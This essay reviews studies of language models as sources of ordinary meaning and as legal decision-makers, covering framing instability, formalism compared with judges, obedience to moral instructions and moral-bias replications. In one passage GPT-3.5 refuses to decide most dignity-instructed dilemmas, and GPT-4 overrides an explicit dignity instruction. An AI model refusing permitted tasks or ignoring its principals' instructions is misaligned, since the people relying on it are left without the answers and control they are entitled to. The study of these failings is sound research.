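All nine formats produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. That figure overstates the instability a judge would see, because few judges would ask a model whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, a question Purushothama and colleagues accept that people find hard too. The human participants answered in only one format, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves on the other eight. But awkward questions explain only part of the models' instability, since the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time even without the four formats that caused the most disagreement.

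The researchers also used R², the square of the correlation described earlier, to measure how well the models' probabilities predicted the share of people who answered "covered". R² is the proportion of the variation in the human shares that a straight line through the model's figures accounts for. With each model in its best format, it ranged from 0.01 for the weakest models to 0.60 for GPT-4, a correlation of about 0.77. The only other model above 0.5 was the instruction-trained Llama with 70 billion parameters, at 0.52. Some of the shortfall comes from the human data, because a share based on 30 people can easily be off by nine percentage points. A second survey would not have matched the first perfectly either.

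GPT-4 picked the majority's verdict in 83 percent of cases, using a cut-off chosen afterwards to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. One of GPT-4's large errors concerned Belinda, a sculptor who filled her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favored coverage.

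### Small models and old models

Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose mostly simple models, such as GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. They wanted to test the claim, made by Newsom and others, that exposure to a vast amount of text qualifies a model as a source on ordinary meaning, so they used models that had little other training. Their results count against that claim, but are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that a judge would use in late 2026.

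The study's figures suggest that better models are more consistent. GPT-4 gave the same answer in all nine formats for only five of the 138 cases, but it gave the same answer in at least seven formats for 125 of them. A follow-up by Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Nathan Schneider, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), collected new human answers to similar cases and tested GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its verdicts were relatively robust to changes in wording but still diverged from people's. Summarizing the group's work in *Speaking of Language* (2026), Schneider and Anastasopoulos write that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones and correlate with human judgments to some degree, but still give some implausible answers when forced to say yes or no.

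There is real evidence for this reply on the reliability gap, but much less that the epistemic gap closes with it, since GPT-5 became more consistent without coming to agree with people. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is arguably more dangerous in court than one whose answers vary, because repeating the question would not expose the problem.

Reasoning does not guarantee stable answers on other legal tasks either. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2026), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of court cases and asked which party should win. Purushothama and colleagues report that the same model sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt. Running the nine-format design on the best models of late 2026, with people also answering all nine formats, would settle the matter.

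### Two thousand paraphrases

The nine formats are artificial, but when judges word the same question differently, they usually do so unintentionally. Jonathan Choi studied that kind of variation in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi took five contract disputes from their article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, covering the facts, the question and the disputed term. He then measured how much the relative probability of the two answers varied across paraphrases. According to Purushothama and colleagues, it varied considerably, and did so across different models, training methods and ways of turning a model's output into a verdict.

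Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the machine-written versions changed the wording substantially, which is a weakness in the design. If a paraphrase drops a detail or sharpens a vague phrase, a different answer may be sensible because the question has changed. Their own nine formats avoid this by keeping the content fixed, but they sound less like anything a judge would write. Each study compensates fairly well for the other's weakness, but they may share another, since some of the variation in both could come from how researchers score the models' output.

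*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) raises a different objection, that Choi reports how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict flips, although the verdict is what matters to the parties. Suppose the probability of "covered" runs from 55 to 98 percent across 2,000 paraphrases. The spread is wide, but every paraphrase favours coverage. If the probability runs only from 46 to 54 percent, the spread is small, but the winner depends on the phrasing. A court therefore needs to know where the middle of the spread lies, as well as its width, to judge how much to worry.

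*Generative Gap Filling* adds that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so courts can decide when to rely on it or be sceptical. A judge could use Choi's method as a safeguard by having a clerk generate several hundred paraphrases and disregarding the model whenever a sizeable share of the verdicts went the other way. This would be a sound way to detect an unstable answer, but it would not detect a stable answer that differs from what people think.

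Another possibility is to average over the wordings. This can remove some distortions completely. Suppose a model's underlying probability of "covered" is c, and that it also has a habit of agreeing, which adds t to the probability of "yes" whatever the statement. The two agreement questions then give

"Do you agree that he is covered?" P(covered) = c + t

"Do you agree that he is not covered?" P(covered) = 1 − (1 − c + t) = c − t

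and the average of the two is c. With c at 0.6 and t at 0.3, the first question produces a confident "covered" (0.9), the second a fairly confident "not covered" (0.3), and the average gives back 0.6.

The arithmetic works only if the habit is equally strong for both statements and the wordings are balanced. Adding a third question that also invites agreement with "covered" would push the average up again. More importantly, c may have nothing to do with public opinion, even once it is recovered. Purushothama and colleagues report the correlation with people separately for each format, so their results don't show whether an average over formats would do better. The case for averaging currently rests more on statistics and common sense than on tests against human answers.

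### What the makers of a chatbot add

Newsom trusted chatbots mainly because they learn from the whole range of written English, from novels to comment threads. Waldon and colleagues object that this describes only the first stage in making a commercial product. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. They then train it on ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of what the raters like. When someone uses the finished chatbot, the company adds hidden instructions to the question and may filter the reply.

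The later stages of training have a large effect. When asked for a haiku about the Georgetown Hoyas football team, GPT-4o wrote one. Davinci-002, which has had only the first stage of training, continued the request as if it came from a competition announcement and promised winners a free pass to the next game. The helpful manner that makes a chatbot usable in a judge's chambers comes from material that its developers commissioned or generated, not from a record of how people talk.

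Some of that material is also poor. In a public set of ratings compiled by the chipmaker Nvidia, a model was asked for rhymes for "flung" and offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung". The raters gave it three out of four for helpfulness and two out of four for correctness. Waldon and colleagues concede that a few bad examples from public datasets show little about the private data behind ChatGPT or Claude, but part of their point is that nobody outside the companies can check that data.

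They did not measure how this further training changes judgments about meaning, but the insurance study allows a rough comparison. Before instruction training, the Llama model with eight billion parameters found coverage in 80 of the 138 cases, and afterwards in none. One Gemma model went from 39 to 131. A developer's choices can evidently reverse a model's verdicts, as the argument predicts. However, such training does not only take models further from ordinary speakers. In four of the six comparable pairs, the trained version tracked people better in its best format than the untrained one did. For the largest Llama models, R² rose from 0.25 to 0.52. The training that turns a model into a chatbot may therefore also help it match people's judgments.

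Waldon and colleagues also argue that a model asked about a word may be imitating the dictionaries, textbooks and forum posts in its training data, where people explain words to each other. Newsom had supposed that it would draw on the countless uses of "landscaping" in that data. In support of the concern, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that models generally assign a higher probability to the grammatical "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied", but may give an answer that conflicts with those probabilities when asked outright whether a sentence is good English. If the same happens with vocabulary, a chatbot could call trampoline work landscaping even though the probabilities it assigns to words imply that people rarely use "landscaping" that way.

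Waldon and colleagues also tried to change a model's answer without using an obviously slanted question. They used Ministral-8B, a small open model, at a low temperature and with a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce the results. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", the model said that it could be considered a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that it is not typically considered landscaping. They describe the addition as neutral, but it hints that the answer might be no, and a person might be influenced by it too. They present the exercise as a proof of concept, and it should be treated as no more than that, because it used one small model and one reply to each prompt.

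### Moving the judgment somewhere else

Newsom thought judges would be less able to shop around for a helpful answer with chatbots than with dictionaries, at least if they disclosed what they had asked. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen dispute this in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). A judge who consults a model still has to choose the model, the wording and how much of the case to include, and the judge's own views can influence any of these choices. Andrew Coan and Harry Surden reach a similar conclusion about constitutional cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025). They argue that a model's answers depend heavily on how the question is framed, and that the decision to use a model at all is a judgment that needs its own justification.

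The Hurricane Katrina experiment that opens Arbel and Hoffman's article illustrates this best. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, like coordinates, and texts with related meanings tend to lie close together. Arbel and Hoffman measured how close the insurance clause lay to various natural and man-made causes of flooding. The two kinds of cause were mixed together, so Arbel and Hoffman concluded that the distinction made little difference to the meaning of "flood".

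Grimmelmann and colleagues noticed that the code contained two choices that the article never mentioned: the reference point for measuring distances and the method for putting results from different models on a common scale. They repeated the analysis with a reasonable alternative for each. A simpler scale weakened the original finding. A different reference point made the experiment fail its own quality check, which used unrelated words to confirm that the method was working. With both changes, the natural and man-made causes separated, and the conclusion reversed. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that the choices decided the result and that no reader of the article would have known about them, though they don't accuse Arbel and Hoffman of choosing badly.

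Supporters of the method can fairly answer that every other tool has the same defect. Waldon and colleagues agree that judges have a lot of freedom in choosing which dictionary, collection of texts or canon (a traditional maxim of interpretation) to use. They also cite research showing that people who interpret legal texts tend to overestimate how many others share their reading. If unaided judges are just as unreliable, instability is a reason for caution about all the methods and no particular reason to avoid models.

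Direct evidence supports this reply. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez (2025) put questions of ordinary meaning from real American cases to judges, lawyers, lay people and models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of the items, and on 83 percent of those where the majority was clear. According to Martínez, the models predicted the consensus about as well as judges in the original cases had with canons and dictionaries, but no better. Arbel's experiments lacked this comparison. Purushothama and colleagues respond that judges should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. That is reasonable advice, but on Martínez's figures it applies equally to the canons and dictionaries judges already use.

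The comparison can't settle whether the errors are equally easy to catch. If a judge quotes one dictionary and ignores four others, the losing party can consult the other four and point out the omission on appeal. To challenge a chatbot's answer, a party would need the same model with the same hidden instructions, but the company may have changed the instructions or withdrawn the model, as happened with the model in the Famiglio experiment. Open models kept in a public archive would largely solve that problem, but the chatbots Newsom consulted were not of that kind.

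## The case that matching people is the wrong test of a legal decision-maker

Supporters and critics of Newsom's method disagree about whether models match ordinary people, but both treat a match as the goal. Some legal scholars think this is the wrong goal for anything that decides cases. A model that sided with the public against an unpopular law, or against a hated defendant whom the law protects, would match public opinion but decide the case badly. Comparing models with judges instead doesn't obviously fix the problem, because judges can fail to follow the law too.

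This goes back to an old dispute about how judges decide. Formalism means deciding by legal rules and precedent alone, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. The legal realists of the early twentieth century argued that experience, policy and a sense of fairness also shape judges' rulings. Researchers can now test which description fits a language model, because several groups of judges have decided invented cases under controlled conditions.

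### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave judges a simulated appeal adapted from a real case at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions, in which the precedent either supported or went against the lower court's decision, and the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically. The defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question.

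The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the share who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned what the defendant was like. The team's later paper, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), compared the 31 US federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed the precedent rather than sympathy for the defendant.

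*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o the same case. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's portrayal did not, so the model behaved like the students rather than the judges. Memorisation, a worry with the moral ratings, can't easily explain this. The results for judges were published in 2016, and a model that simply reproduced them would have been influenced by the defendant's portrayal.

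Eric Posner and Shivam Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited. GPT-4o's answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of their paper reported "little success" with such prompts, and the abstract as revised that October reports no success.

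Later work suggests that "little" was more accurate. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six vignette experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, reduced their formalism somewhat, though they stayed far more rigid than people. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas people gave weight to both. So the formalism these models show when asked to be judges may not reflect a fixed preference for rules.

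However, GPT-4o does seem to favor strict enforcement when it hasn't been asked to act as a judge. Ori Katz's research page, *AI and the Law* at Bar-Ilan University, describes experiments in which one party to a contract falls into real hardship. People sometimes waived their rights and took on part of the other side's loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

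The evidence about the judges is weaker than the evidence about the model. Only about eight judges decided each version of the war-crimes case, so the true effect of sympathy could be much smaller than 45 points, or larger. Other evidence also suggests that sympathy affects judges. Researchers writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describe judges who were more willing to strike down a jail's strip-search policy when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though the judges knew their ruling would cover every inmate. But a later experiment with 61 federal judges, which Posner and Saran used next, found no effect of sympathy.

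The finding on precedent has held up better. Spamann and co-authors (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including China, France and the United States, and reported in *Judges in the Lab* that precedent again made no difference. The judges may still have been following the law, since Spamann and Klöhn call the precedent in the original case weak, and a judge may properly give a weak precedent little weight. A model whose decisions depend strongly on that precedent could be treating it as more binding than it is.

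### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The 61 judges had a more mundane case with a clearer legal answer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave them 50 minutes and a realistic file on a car accident. The judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas or Nebraska, and the choice affected how much the plaintiff could recover because one of those states capped damages. Klerman and Spamann varied where the court sat (Wyoming or South Dakota), whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

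Wyoming follows a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If the parties' shared home counts for most under that standard, the answers come out like this:

| Court sits in | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
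|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Posner and Saran gave this case to a range of models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the outcome scored as legally correct in every run, while the judges had reached it 52 percent of the time. Some other models fell in between. GPT-5 did equally well whether the court had a rule or a standard to apply. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

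Random guessing would score about 52 percent on a question with two possible answers, but so would either of two fixed habits. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would score 50 percent, by being right in both Wyoming versions and wrong in both South Dakota ones. A judge who always awarded full compensation would also score 50 percent, because the cap applies in half the versions. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted on a blog, they say that judges given the standard tended to decide by the old place-of-accident rule, and that judges tended to favour the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard. Their 2021 working paper adds that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. With 61 judges, the 52 percent is also uncertain by about 13 points either way.

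The scoring is hard to dispute for Wyoming, where a judge who applies the law of the parties' home state has either got the law wrong or chosen not to follow it. It is more open to dispute for South Dakota, which uses the "most significant relationship" test. That test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law, which tells courts to weigh the place of the injury, the place of the careless conduct and where the parties live, among other things. In injury cases, the Restatement starts from the law of the place of injury and departs from it only if another state has a more significant relationship. A South Dakota judge who counted the links to each state and chose the law of the place where the accident happened could credibly defend that choice.

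South Dakota's precedents support the researchers' answer. In a case reproduced by Justia, a free library of American law, a passenger on a chartered bus fell on its steps in Missouri. The passenger and the bus company were both from South Dakota, and the state's supreme court approved the use of South Dakota law, favouring the shared home over the scene of the accident. The experiment was slightly different because the parties' home was neither the state where the court sat nor the state of the accident. One can fairly say that the home-state answer is the better one in South Dakota, but a judge who gives the other answer has not made the same sort of mistake as a judge who ignores Wyoming's rule.

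Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, to keep its scoring the same as Klerman and Spamann's, but it concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives. If so, GPT-5's perfect score shows accuracy in Wyoming, but in South Dakota it shows only that GPT-5 consistently chooses the reading the researchers prefer, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that GPT-5 is right.

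Two further reasons count against reading the comparison as a contest. In an ordinary case, a federal judge's law clerks would usually research a technical question like this one before the judge considered it. Also, GPT-5's training data may have included a discussion of the correct answers, since Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public since 2021. This is a more serious worry here than in the war-crimes case because this time the model gave the answers that the published study scores as correct. Researchers could easily address this second problem by testing the model on a new accident with different states.

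### Whether judges' departures are worth keeping

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran find that models follow the law more faithfully than judges, but they argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided the war-crimes case much as law students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless we think students make better judges than professionals do. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes both passages and found the second very funny.

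In an April 2026 lecture, Posner asked more bluntly, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He thinks the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the reasons that judges publish. Judges learn that story too, but they also know how courts work, what other judges will tolerate and what happens to people after a ruling, very little of which gets into written opinions.

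The argument from the students seems weaker than the joke. Students lack a judge's experience in handling witnesses, spotting bad arguments and much else, and following precedent may be one of the few things they do as well as anyone. Resembling them in that one respect doesn't make a model a worse judge overall. Neither experiment measured whether judges who depart from the law get better results, which would be useful to know.

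The war-crimes case is also an awkward example of wise departure. If the judges had a good reason to think the sympathetic defendant deserved mercy, at least some of them would presumably have written it down. Instead, they discussed precedent, which had no effect on their decisions, and didn't mention the defendant's character, which apparently influenced them. A losing party can appeal against a bad reason only if the judge states it. Posner's first objection to AI judges is that the reasons a model gives may not be the real causes of its decision, and on this evidence the same is true of federal judges.

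His general point still holds, because legislators can't foresee everything. A rule that works well in most cases will sometimes produce a result that its makers would have rejected, and somebody has to notice when it does. Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases in which we want rules applied strictly and emotion only gets in the way. Private arbitration may be an exception, since the parties can agree in advance to a cheap decision that applies the rules literally. Posner expects AI to become common in arbitration before it does in courts, and the American Arbitration Association already has a system. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he wants a person to decide close cases in court, so that others can dispute the choice.

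### Forty-one dilemmas and four instructions

A legislature that wanted a model to do more than apply rules literally could tell it which values to apply. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested whether this works, using 41 moral dilemmas. Most were similar to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian, who judges the choice by its consequences, would save the five, while a deontologist, who judges it by duties and rights, may hold that nobody can trade one life against others.

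Nobody expects a court to leave such decisions to a chatbot. Engel and colleagues chose these dilemmas because the conflict of values is plain and data on people's answers already existed. The data came from earlier experiments by John Mikhail and from neal.fun, a website where visitors play through absurd trolley problems. Those visitors are not a representative sample of the public, which weakens any claim about what people in general think.

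The team put each dilemma to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini between 25 and 100 times per setting, and counted how often the model intervened, sacrificing some people to save others. People intervened 52 percent of the time on average, and the models 64 percent. GPT-3.5 intervened about as often as people, at about 54 percent, while the two newer models did so much more often. The models also did not distinguish between dilemmas as people did. When the share of people willing to intervene was 10 percentage points higher in one dilemma than in another, the models' share was only about 3 points higher.

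Engel and colleagues then added an instruction. One version said that human dignity is absolute and rules out any weighing of lives. Another said that dignity matters but allows balancing, and a third told the models to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often each model intervened. The GPT-3.5 figures are calculated from the pooled averages and the other two models' results.

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
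|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives saved | 11% | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 82% | 87% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 appears to follow the instruction on the second line, but it refused to decide in 69 percent of runs, and the researchers counted a refusal as not intervening. GPT-4's choices mostly stayed the same. In one dilemma, a surgeon can save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for her organs, and GPT-4 chose the operation almost every time, even when told that dignity was absolute. The set-up may have encouraged this slightly, because the researchers added a line about pulling a lever to some of the dilemmas that had no trolley. Only o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, reliably followed the dignity instruction.

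Engel and colleagues say that o3-mini ignored the instruction to balance, but that is a harsh reading. The instruction says that dignity and the number of lives saved both count, without saying how much, so no particular rate of intervention would show obedience. A model could weigh both and still save the five in most cases. GPT-4's result does look bad, because it intervened more often when told to balance than when told nothing, even though the balancing text opens by calling dignity the guiding factor. Katz and Zamir's results also make the harsh reading more believable, because their models, too, could follow one value or the other on request but did not combine them. Much of law consists of combining such values, so whether models can do this matters more to courts than how they decide trolley cases.

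Engel and colleagues care whether a model obeys instructions because they don't think its final goal should be to match popular opinion. The law often differs from what most people would choose. In a democracy, the choice of what the law should be belongs to the legislature and other bodies with constitutional authority, not to the companies that design models. Judges aren't a representative sample of the public, and nobody screens most of them for their moral views, so the legal system binds them to the law. A model that advises judges should be bound in the same way, so the important test is whether its answers change when the lawmaker's instructions do.

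German law limits how the state may weigh lives, and a poll of Germans would not change that limit. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft about to be used as a weapon against people in a building. Under the German view of dignity, the state may not weigh the passengers' lives against those on the ground, however many there are.

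In the experiment, o3-mini's answers were further from people's when it followed the dignity instruction than when it had no instruction. Scoring it on agreement with people would therefore have penalized it for following the instruction.

The evidence on obedience is dated, because o3-mini was an early reasoning model. Engel and colleagues also did not give the models worked examples or train them further. They expect newer models to do better, but they want every new version tested before courts use it, because a lawyer could not have learned from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-4 would override the dignity instruction or that GPT-3.5 would decline to answer.

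### Three targets

These studies compare models with three standards, and the same answer can match one but not another. The standards are lay opinion, or what ordinary people would answer; judges' practice, or what judges actually decide; and the law as enacted, or what statutes, constitutions and binding precedents require.

Suppose a South Dakota court hears a case about an accident in a state without a damages cap, and both parties are from a state that has one. *Silicon Formalism* scores applying the cap as the legally correct answer. The judges in the experiment tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, which gives full compensation. A model that applies the cap therefore gets the law right but doesn't match what the judges tended to do. Nobody has asked lay people, but if most of them favored full compensation, the model wouldn't match them either.

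*Deleon* shows how lay opinion can differ from the law. If ordinary speakers share the chatbots' definition of "physically restrained", then "not restrained" accurately reports lay opinion but was still the wrong answer under the court's precedents.

Some researchers deliberately use judges' practice as the standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) takes judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while accepting that nobody knows the correct one. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the paper infers that models which pass this test are closer to any plausible right answer. But a model can be closer to the average than the judges are and still be further from the right answer. Suppose four judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 5, and they are 2 years away from it on average. A model that gives 6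 years is only 1 year away, but if the correct sentence under the law were 3 years, the model would be 3 years out and the judges only 2.5 on average. Staying close to the average is a good way to reduce disparity between sentences, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, goes further, arguing that even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would not be a desirable judge, because its predictions would rest on correlations in legal texts.

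Sometimes the legal answer depends on how people ordinarily use a word, as when a law leaves "landscaping" undefined. Under a standard such as reasonable care, the answer depends partly on the judge's own sense of what people ought to do. The enacted law then doesn't supply a single correct answer, so a researcher who marks one as correct is choosing whose judgment should fill the gap.

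## Does agreement carry over from one question to another?

When nobody has surveyed the public on a question, a court can only go by how closely models have matched people's answers to other questions. Even if GPT-4 judges deception much as people do, the evidence so far suggests that this is only a weak reason to trust it on consent or negligence.

### Eight experiments on four models

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeating eight published experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all long since replaced by newer models. They collected 100 responses from each model per experiment (200 for the one on consent) and averaged the responses for each condition, meaning each version of a story.

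The table shows how closely each model's averages correlated with people's. It leaves out an experiment on intentional action, which had only two conditions. A dash marks a model that gave too few usable answers.

| Experiment | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.96 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Breaking a rule | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
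| Hindsight, one outcome shown | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Questionnaire on moral values | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Causation | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Consent | 0.58 | – | 0.13 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 did best overall, but even its correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.96. Some of this variation could be chance, because each correlation is calculated from only 9 to 31 averages. On consent, GPT-4's true correlation could plausibly be between −0.14 and 0.90. The models' responses in particular experiments are better evidence that agreement varies.

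The experiment on intentional action uses a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. A company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing how it will affect the environment, and says he doesn't care about that effect. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. In Knobe's original study, 82 percent of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally, a difference of 59 percentage points. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the difference was 100 points, because every answer was "intentional" for the harm and "not intentional" for the help. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A court relying on any of the first three models would have concluded that the public was unanimous, when about a fifth of people disagreed with the majority in each version.

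Hindsight matters in negligence cases because a jury judges a precaution after learning that someone got hurt. In the experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, people read about someone taking a risk and estimated the chance of a bad outcome. They then learned what happened and judged the case again. A bad outcome raised their ratings of its likelihood, negligence, blame and deserved punishment. The largest of these effects in people was 0.83 standard deviations, while the effects in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers, too few to support a firm conclusion.

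Another version of the experiment showed each person both outcomes. People then largely corrected for the outcome, which made little difference except to their ratings of blame and punishment. GPT-4 showed the same pattern more sharply, with no detectable effect on anything except blame and punishment. Gemini Pro showed no detectable effect at all, Claude 2.1's effects mostly stayed large, and most of Llama 2's grew. Yet this experiment produced some of the highest correlations between models and people in the table, probably because the averages seem to mix probabilities from 0 to 100 with ratings from 1 to 7. Any model that put probabilities near 50 and ratings near 4 would correlate strongly with people, however it reacted to the outcome.

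Demaree-Cotton and Sommers studied consent using stories in which someone agrees to a medical procedure, to sex or to let the police in. The character either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't, or is incapable of it. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the consent at 5.98 when the character thought the decision through and 6.38 when the character could have but didn't. The small increase may be chance, but participants clearly didn't give lower ratings when a capable character failed to think the decision through. They did give a lower rating, 4.78, when the character was incapable of it.

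All three models with usable answers rated consent as less valid when a capable person hadn't thought about it. But their average ratings differed widely, at 6.18 for GPT-4, about 4.2 for Gemini Pro and 2.22 for Llama 2. By Llama 2's ratings, even a capable adult who had thought carefully hadn't validly consented. Scholars of law and medical ethics generally hold that valid consent must be autonomous, and the models' ranking of the cases fits that view better than the public's does. The models in Arbel's negligence study also leaned towards legal doctrine.

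In the causation experiment by Icard and colleagues, two employees, Suzy and Billy, both enter a room at 9am and set off a motion detector. The boss has either allowed Billy to be there or forbidden it. In one version the detector goes off only if two people are present, and in the other one person is enough. When it takes two, people see Billy as more of a cause if he was forbidden to be there than if he was allowed, but when one is enough, they see him as less of a cause. Icard and colleagues think people imagine what would have happened if Billy had obeyed. The detector that needs two people would have stayed silent, but Suzy would have set off the other one anyway.

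When the detector needed two people, all four models, like the human participants, rated Billy as more of a cause if he disobeyed. When one person was enough, participants did the opposite, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated a disobedient Billy as more of a cause. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 moved in the same direction as participants, though by amounts small enough to be chance. Yet GPT-4 has the highest correlation for causation and Claude 2.1 has none, so anyone choosing a model by its correlation would have picked one that got the experiment's main finding wrong.

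### What a correlation can hide

This can happen because much of the variation in a set of vignettes may come from differences between the stories rather than the feature the researcher is studying. Suppose people rate blame from 0 to 10 in three stories, each with and without an injury at the end. Models A and B are invented.

| Story | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending a faulty bicycle, no injury | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
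| Lending a faulty bicycle, injury | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Leaving ice on a doorstep, no injury | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Leaving ice on a doorstep, injury | 5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Driving drunk, no injury | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Driving drunk, injury | 8 | 8.5 | 7 |
| **Effect of the injury** | **+1** | **+2** | **−1** |
| **Correlation with people** | | **0.98** | **0.92** |

The injury affects Model A's judgments twice as much as people's, yet their correlation is almost perfect. It affects Model B's judgments in the opposite direction, but the correlation is still 0.92 because the model, like people, rates driving drunk as much worse than lending a faulty bicycle. If a study reports only the correlation, a court can't tell whether the injury affects a model's judgments as it affects people's.

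Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to show the same effects as people, only larger. They look larger partly because an effect in standard deviations is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. A difference of one point counts as 0.5 standard deviations if the spread is 2 points, and as 4 if the spread is 0.25. Models' answers usually vary less than people's, so the same difference counts as a much larger effect. The hindsight figures therefore probably overstate how much models exaggerate the effect. The chairman result doesn't have this problem, because there the percentages themselves moved further apart.

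### Doing nothing and saying no

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found one human bias that models exaggerate and another bias that people barely share. A court might correct for the models' biases by scaling their effects down if exaggeration were the only difference between models and people.

Researchers gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought.

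Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal harm caused by acting. People have this bias, and the models had it more strongly in the moral dilemmas. It also made the models seem more altruistic than people, because their extra altruism came from cases in which the altruistic option was to do nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

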